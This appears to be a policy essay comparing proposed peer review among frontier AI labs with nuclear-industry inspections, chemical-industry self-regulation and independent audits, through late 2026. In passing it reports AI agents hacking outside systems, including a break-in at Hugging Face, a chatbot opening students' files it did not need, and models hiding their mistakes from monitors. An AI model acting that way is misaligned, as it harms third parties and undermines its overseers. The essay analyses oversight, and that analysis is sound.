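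No federal law requires film or video game ratings. Cinemas and shops enforce them by turning children away, and large retailers and console makers refuse to sell unrated games. The ESRB can also fine a publisher up to $1 million for hiding content.

The Federal Trade Commission checked compliance by sending unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds to shops and cinemas. In 2000, 85% of them were able to buy a game rated for people aged 17 and over, compared with 13% in the survey published in 2013. Cinemas improved less. They sold tickets for R-rated films to about half of the children in 2000 and to 24% in the later survey.

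These surveys measured whether shops obeyed the ratings but didn't check that the ratings were accurate. In 2005 a Dutch programmer unlocked a sex scene that the makers of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* had left hidden in the game's files. The raters had relied on the publisher's material and had never seen the scene. The ESRB changed the rating to adults only, big retailers stopped selling that version, and publishers now have to disclose hidden content too. A lab that chose what its reviewers saw could mislead them in the same way.

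Musk's comparison with ratings fits how they began, but little else about them. His main reason for using competitors as reviewers is their expertise, which a ratings board doesn't need because parents can judge a film by watching it. Nobody can tell by looking at an AI model whether it would help make a nerve agent. Ratings also depend on shops and console makers for enforcement, whereas AI labs sell much of their work directly to users. The closest equivalents to shops are the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell models, but all three companies also develop their own.

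### Utilities that inspect each other's nuclear plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards in addition to following the government's, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to StoneTurn (2011), a consultancy that reviewed safety at nuclear sites, the utilities also wanted to avoid stricter rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

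The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described the inspections of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2011, when it considered INPO as a model for oil companies. INPO inspects every site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third of them work for INPO permanently, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest join just for that inspection and must come from utilities other than the one being inspected. The team spends two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where it watches staff at work and in simulator exercises. It then writes a report.

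INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5, and uses the grades for what StoneTurn calls "management by embarrassment". Once a year its president privately reveals all the grades to the utilities' chief executives. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain why on the spot. A 5, which no plant had received since the late 1980s, leads to a shutdown. At a larger dinner, INPO names only the plants that got a 1.

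A poor grade also costs a utility money. The utilities insure their plants against damage through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which can read the grades at INPO's office and charges well-rated plants lower premiums. No utility had left INPO by 2011. One that did would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, and would probably lose its cover anyway.

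INPO showed its power at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where some employees slept on the job. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems to the owner, Philadelphia Electric, and followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters, but the company's response did not satisfy them. Prompted by INPO's concerns, the NRC then ordered a shutdown. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan to restart the plant, an industry panel assembled by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. Pressure from other utilities was not enough until the regulator closed the plant.

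Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits INPO with transforming the industry's attitude to safety. The title refers to the utilities' belief that an accident at any plant could ruin them all. Rees conducted more than 100 interviews and obtained internal INPO documents through the Tennessee Valley Authority, which must answer freedom-of-information requests because it is federally owned. The National Commission largely agreed with Rees, pointing out that reactors had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because the NRC was inspecting the same plants and every nuclear utility belonged to INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison.

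The system has also failed. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid. StoneTurn notes that the NRC had recently rated the plant a top performer. INPO's regular inspections had not prevented the damage.

The public couldn't check how INPO had graded Davis-Besse, because the grades are secret. INPO argues that people at a plant speak more freely to inspectors when the results stay private. In 1985 the utilities commissioned a review, and the industry rejected only one of its recommendations, which was to name the best and worst plants. The NRC can at least read the reports. If rival labs kept their reviews of each other's models private, a government body would need to see them, or nobody outside the industry could tell whether the reviewers were too lenient.

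### Why utilities had less reason to harm each other

In the 1980s most American utilities were regulated monopolies with their own territories. When Peach Bottom closed, a household in Philadelphia could not switch to a utility in Georgia, so an inspector from Georgia had nothing to gain by exaggerating the plant's faults. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, list weak competition among the reasons for INPO's success. By contrast, when an AI lab delays a model, its customers can move to a competitor the same day.

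Nuclear inspectors also had few trade secrets to learn from the plants they visited. American reactors use a small number of well-known designs, and electricity from one plant is the same as electricity from another. The National Commission expected oil companies to find a similar scheme harder because their technology varied more and they might not want competitors to see it. AI labs have even more to protect, because a rival could use a model's outputs to train its own, a practice known as distillation.

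INPO survived after many states opened their electricity markets to competition from the late 1990s, which is some reason to think peer review can withstand a degree of rivalry. But by then the utilities had been inspecting each other for more than a decade, and their insurer expected them to continue.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Chemical companies compete much more directly than those utilities did, and their best-known attempt at self-policing had mixed results. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% a decade earlier. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association had made all its members adopt Responsible Care, a programme with six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing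 their waste, for instance, but did not specify by how much. Companies assessed their own progress, and the programme did not require anyone else to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox published their study in 2000, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox compared members with non-members using data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Each plant had to report its toxic emissions to the government. King and Lenox weighted these emissions by how dangerous each chemical was, then estimated how much a plant of the same size in the same part of the industry would normally emit that year. A plant scored as relatively dirty if it emitted more than its estimate. They averaged the scores for each company and tracked the averages from year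 to year.

Dirtier companies were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, and King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made them improve faster. In some analyses members improved more slowly than non-members, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. Their study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but that can't be attributed to the programme if its members did no better than other companies.

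A later, less favourable study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), examined 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the kinds of companies that chose to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

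In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found much better results for accidents. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would be about 15% from the same starting point. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is uncertain.

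Responsible Care may have worked better on accidents than on emissions because accidents are easier to notice. An explosion damages the company's own plant and can turn the public against the whole industry, so companies have good reason to help each other prevent accidents as well as to prevent their own. Few people notice if a factory emits slightly more than it should. If the same is true of AI, rival labs might cooperate well on preventing a spectacular cyberattack but badly on problems like models flattering users, which can harm many people without making the news.

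The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major crisis, and less once the industry had its self-regulatory body. A company could therefore benefit from the programme without reducing its pollution. Labs could benefit from peer review in the same way if the public took "reviewed by competitors" to mean "safe".

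The trade association did tighten the rules. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to King and Lenox that it had replaced the old codes and introduced a security programme that outsiders would verify. Outside certification of the wider programme became compulsory in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. The certifiers may have made little difference, or serious accidents may be too rare for a study of that size to detect an effect.

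### The conditions for peer review, and whether AI labs meet them

King and Lenox suspected that INPO succeeded where Responsible Care struggled because informed outsiders could punish a company that did not comply. King later added, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes also have impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules. Together with the differences in competition and access, this suggests four conditions for peer review to work. These conditions are drawn from very few cases, and INPO met all four, so it is impossible to tell which mattered most.

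| Condition | Nuclear utilities under INPO | Chemical companies under the early Responsible Care | AI labs under Musk's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accident at one company hurts the others | Yes, through public opinion, regulation and shared insurance | Yes, mainly through public opinion | Partly, but competitors may also gain customers |
| Reviewers have good access | Two weeks on site, with the plant's data | No outside reviewers required | A week or two of API access |
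| Ignoring the reviewers is costly | Higher premiums, lost insurance, lost jobs | Expulsion possible but never used | A public warning and perhaps lawsuits |
| A credible regulator stands behind them | Yes, the NRC can close a plant | Regulators existed, but did not check the programme | Officials may intervene, with doubtful legal powers |

AI labs already share some losses, as OpenAI found when limits on GPT-5.6 followed the action against Fable. But OpenAI could also have gained some of Anthropic's customers while Fable was offline. A large enough catastrophe would hurt every lab, so each has a reason to look for the worst dangers in the others' models. In the other industries, though, that reason became strong enough only after a disaster. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby group, resisted stricter safety management rules for years before the Deepwater Horizon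 blowout killed 11 workers in 2010. The break-ins of summer 2026 were alarming, but they did far less damage than Three Mile Island or Bhopal.

Reviewers under Musk's plan would have much worse access than INPO's do. A rival lab could send prompts to a new model but could not watch the developer's staff at work or examine how they handled alarms. OpenAI missed repeated warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, and a visiting team like INPO's might have noticed that OpenAI's staff had not followed them up. The team would have needed good records to do so. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) describes auditing a university's chatbot that had opened students' personal files unnecessarily. Engineers fixed the fault, but nobody officially recorded it, and August found that most organisations keep no records of such near misses. INPO removes the plant's name before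 sharing useful lessons with all its members. Labs could do the same on Musk's regular calls, and the anonymity might make them more willing to admit mistakes.

Penalties are a harder problem. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each company to leave the effort to others. Musk relies on the threat of lawsuits. The nuclear utilities had a better penalty because a bad grade raised a plant's insurance premiums before anyone was hurt. AI labs could copy it by setting up a mutual insurer and making peer review a condition of cover. Each lab would then help pay for its competitors' accidents, giving it another reason to report real faults. The insurer could not cover a catastrophe, however. Even nuclear operators depend on a federal law that limits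 their liability.

INPO also had the backing of the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO twice reported its own assessment to the NRC, and one report led to a shutdown. In the summer of 2026, an AI lab had much less idea what would follow a competitor's complaint, as Anthropic discovered with Fable.

Musk wanted government to step in last, but the NRC never waited for INPO. It had its own inspectors at the same plants and could act on what they found. The National Commission concluded that self-policing could supplement government oversight but not replace it. As a warning, it cited a voluntary programme, begun in 2004, under which the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks. The agency's chairman ended it during the 2008 financial crisis, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

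Even a strong regulator can come to rely too heavily on an industry's own inspectors. Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) argues that utilities resisted government inspection of their management in the 1980s and that the NRC left the job to INPO. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) records that an NRC official asked its title question in 1987. The NRC could have taken the work back, but a government that had never learned to test frontier models itself would find it much harder to step in if the labs reviewed one another too leniently.

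## September to December 2026: what labs and governments agreed to instead

Musk's September proposal was one of several plans for outside review of frontier models. By early December the White House had backed a different one, in which each lab hires an auditor and competitors have no formal role.

### A standards body and the FRONTIER Act

On 14 September, the day Musk spoke to the All-In Summit, CNN reported that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before deployment. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) summarises the CNN story and traces the talks to Hassabis's July essay proposing such a body. The talks began before Amodei called for a slowdown.

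Three companies could set up a testing organisation by themselves, but only a law could let it bar models that failed from the American market, as Hassabis eventually wanted. Rubio-Licht names only those three companies as participants. The absence of xAI does not necessarily mean that Musk objected, since he had called Hassabis's plan a good starting point.

Hassabis had hoped to have the body working by the end of 2026. That date now looks optimistic, because *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), an Axios column of 2 December on what the labs were asking for, does not mention the body.

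OpenAI was also backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. The bill would require frontier labs to embed outside evaluators in their development work, according to a Politico story that Rubio-Licht cites. Amodei had promised such evaluators voluntarily three days earlier.

The bill is unlikely to pass soon. VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws by 2 December, and any bill the current Congress doesn't pass will lapse in early January 2027. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that technical progress had overtaken the proposals of an earlier House task force and that consensus was "elusive".

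OpenAI's support for the bill contrasts with its lobbying in the states. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and elsewhere. OpenAI may prefer one national rule to many local ones. But supporting a federal bill carries little risk for the company while Congress is deadlocked, whereas a state audit law could bind it quite soon.

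### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The executives who signed were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Huang of Nvidia, and Musk for xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amazon, whose researchers found the Fable jailbreak, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

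The document is two pages long, including the signatures. It sets out four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It also makes sure that models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
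3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

The first layer applies during training, so it covers models that only a lab's own staff use, which Musk's review before release would miss. But none of the four layers involves competitors. The closest thing to Musk's plan is a promise that the companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Musk had wanted calls about current problems, such as an internet connection left open in a test. Meetings about best practices might never get to those problems, though the companies could use the same meetings for both.

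Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it has no enforcement mechanism. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and both Amodei and Zuckerberg described the accord as a start. David Sacks, the White House adviser, was more satisfied and credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility. The vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

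Trump gave a reason for self-policing that resembles one of Musk's. He told reporters it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they were so complex. That complexity is a reason to choose outsiders carefully, and the accord he had just signed depends on finding outsiders who can understand the models.

The New York Times published a story relevant to the second layer the same day, reporting that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team offers little protection if managers can overrule it. The board committee is supposed to prevent that, but can do so only if the people raising concerns can reach it without going through the executives who dismissed the warnings.

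### The deadlines of 3 December

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). By mid-October it had started work with a 120-day deadline and told the labs to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The accord gave it no power to impose penalties, but after the export controls on Fable, a lab could hardly assume that the government would do nothing.

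On 3 December the task force met the six companies, including SpaceX, which owns xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates the companies agreed to.

| Layer of the accord | Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and other controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Monitoring and other controls | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
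| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The companies remain free to miss these dates, and the auditors' findings have no deadline. A company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on 31 December. Its board committee might then meet in January to review controls that were only a few days old, before the auditor had reported any findings. The timetable is still an improvement on the September commitments, which had no dates.

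Forming an internal safety team is probably a bigger change for SpaceX than for Anthropic or OpenAI, which already employ many safety researchers. Musk has four weeks to form the team, and he had previously dismissed safety teams as fake departments.

### Auditors compared with competitors

Illinois has gone further than the White House by making outside audits compulsory. Under SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026, large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law of its kind. The audits may never begin, because Congress has repeatedly considered overriding state AI laws. If the audits go ahead, a lab will no longer be able to avoid scrutiny by declining to hire anyone, as the accord allows, or to share its model, as Musk's plan would have allowed.

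An auditor and a competitor would look for different faults. Suppose a lab requires staff to pause a test within 30 minutes of a severe alarm unless they can show that the alarm is false. An auditor picks 40 alarms from the past year and reads the records. Staff followed the rule in 34 cases and let the test run for hours in the other 6. A competitor sending prompts to the finished model would not discover those 6 cases. Failures of this kind preceded the attack on Hugging Face.

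If the monitoring software cannot recognise when a model is hiding its mistakes from users, it raises no alarms, so the auditor has no alarms to sample and the lab passes the audit. A competitor with a good test for dishonesty might find the problem in an afternoon. An auditor could run such tests too, but most auditing firms have never built a frontier model and would have to hire people who had.

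Competitors and auditors also have different biases. A competitor may exaggerate faults to delay a launch, whereas an auditor wants to keep the business of the lab that chooses and pays it.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, so she stands to gain from demand for them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticised the accord for not specifying who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help a lab design its controls and then assess them, or accept a narrow assignment and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. She wanted auditors to disclose their business ties to the lab, publish their methods and submit to independent quality checks.

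These are ordinary requirements in financial auditing, and without them a lab could shop around for a lenient firm. The gap she describes is real, though her own firm might win work under stricter rules.

Anthropic's embedded evaluators would get much better access than an ordinary auditor or a competitor. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that they are to have desks, badges and access to the company's training and safety procedures. They may also publish their main findings, including what access they did not get, without Anthropic's editorial control. METR had no such freedom at OpenAI. But Anthropic made this promise itself and could withdraw it. Ough notes that OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team in 2023 and dissolved it within a year.

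| | Auditor under the accord | Evaluators inside Anthropic | Competitor under Musk's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines | Whether the lab's controls work | Training, safety practices and risk levels | A nearly finished model |
| Access | For the lab and auditor to agree | Much like an employee's | An API, for a week or two |
| Chosen by | The lab | The lab | Nobody, since all the leading labs take part |
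| Likely bias | Wants to keep the client | Wants to keep its access | Gains from a delay, or trades silence for silence |
| Can publish | For the lab and auditor to agree | Yes, without the lab's editing | Yes, at the risk of a lawsuit |
| Can stop a release | No | No | No, unless the government steps in |

Annual audits would also be too infrequent to replace a review of each model. A lab could release five or six major models between audits. An audit could confirm that the lab tests every model properly, but someone would still have to do the testing. A lab could use both, with competitors testing its models and an auditor checking whether it acted on their findings.

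### The case against relying on the companies

In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, an article for the Brookings Institution think tank, former Federal Communications Commission chairman Tom Wheeler argues that self-regulation is insufficient and stresses the need to make sure that labs' decisions serve the public interest. Better testing would not achieve that by itself. An auditor can tell a board that a model helps with 3% of dangerous requests, but under the accord the board still decides whether 3% is acceptable, and its members answer to the company's shareholders, not to the people the model might harm.

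Duball quotes a similar argument made to NPR by Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. Pascal said that the public bears the consequences of the labs' unsafe decisions, and that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risk. Musk's plan also relies on the threat of lawsuits.

The courts have begun to test that idea in a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs say OpenAI violated a California law against computer fraud and that the agents' autonomy is no defence. A win for them would make Musk's threat more credible. The law is still unsettled, and Anthropic warned investors in its share-sale prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply. A company that cannot estimate its liability may become more careful,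 or it may disclose the risk without changing what it does.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wanted standards for measurement, ways to tell the right people outside the lab about a failed test, a duty to fix faults and a clear division of responsibility. She warned that the evaluations could otherwise become "a checkbox exercise". Her criticism applies as much to Musk's plan as to the accord.

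Huang answered critics of the accord by saying that innovation, technology and safety did not conflict, because companies would develop safety technology alongside more capable models. That may be true over several years, but a lab that finds a serious fault the week before a launch has to choose between fixing it and launching on time. Zuckerberg made the more modest argument that the accord was not the only thing the companies would ever do. That is a fair defence of a first step, but critics cannot tell from it when the companies will take another.

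Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected to slowing down at all: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This argument against a moratorium has much less force against an audit, which a lab can undergo while it continues to work.

Sacks had a better objection to detailed rules, which was that big labs could absorb the fixed costs but businesses making many small custom models could not. He called Amodei's plans "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the large companies they are supposed to restrain. A law could exempt small models, as Hassabis proposed. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, because anyone can download one and remove its safeguards. Neither Musk's plan nor the accord addresses that, since both concern a few large companies.

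### The labs' appeals of 30 November

Two months after signing the accord, the leading labs asked for tighter limits. VandeHei and Allen describe statements that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made within hours of each other on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release.

Amodei made the most detailed proposals. He suggested that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and that the government have the authority to block a model's training or release. He argued that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." He also proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

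That waiting period would leave competitors plenty of time to test the model. If they received it on the first day and tested it for two weeks, the developer would have at least six more weeks to fix any problems before using the model to help build its successor.

Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A lab would have to prove that its safeguards worked before crossing the next threshold. They warned that people might not be able to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Their plan depends on measuring intelligence well enough to set the thresholds.

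Hassabis didn't go as far as the other two. He endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and said he looked forward to working with governments on the right balance. Most people would agree with the principle, and a lab could endorse it without delaying anything. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said the same week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

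Suspicion is reasonable when companies ask for rules. Bores noted that technology firms have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and strict rules might protect the leading labs from newcomers. But Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks. In such a close race, a company interested only in appearances would probably have made a smaller sacrifice.

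VandeHei and Allen also repeat a report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. If the labs keep those models for their own use, rivals under Musk's plan would test only the weaker models the labs were willing to sell.

### What Musk has said since September

Musk signed the accord, but three weeks later he was still arguing for peer review. In an interview with his biographer, Walter Isaacson, broadcast on 20 October, he said that laws take years to pass while models change from week to week, according to a Chinese translation on Huxiu. He wanted each lab to give its main competitors full access to test each new model a week before launch. If they found that the model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, the developer would have to postpone the launch and close the gap. He thought commercial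 rivals would be far more reliable than bureaucratic reviewers.

In July Musk expected competitors only to recommend a delay. The delay sounds compulsory in October, though the abridged translation includes no way to enforce it.

Musk had also changed his mind about OpenAI, which he had included in the proposal in September. When Isaacson asked whether the company could take part, Musk thought this would be difficult because OpenAI had lost the credibility that technical cooperation needs. Leaving it out would greatly weaken the plan, because OpenAI is one of the strongest labs and its agents carried out the attack that Musk had given as his main reason for urgency.

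Anthropic seems a more likely partner. Musk told Isaacson that his side had recently supplied Anthropic with computing capacity when it was badly short. The two companies therefore have some experience working together, but Anthropic might hesitate to publish a harsh review of Grok while it depended on Musk for computing capacity.

Musk does not share the hope behind the pact that Hassabis later endorsed. He repeated to Isaacson that people will not be able to control a far more intelligent AI, this time comparing humans to chimpanzees in a nature reserve. His remedy was still to make AI truthful and curious. Peer review could help with part of this, since competitors can test whether a model lies, but they would find it much harder to test whether it will still care about people once it no longer has to obey them.

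In October Musk was still saying that the labs should set up an exchange of unreleased models, and the commitments of 3 December do not include one. Amazon and Microsoft got Claude Mythos Preview before the public, but for defensive cybersecurity work, not to judge whether Anthropic should release it.
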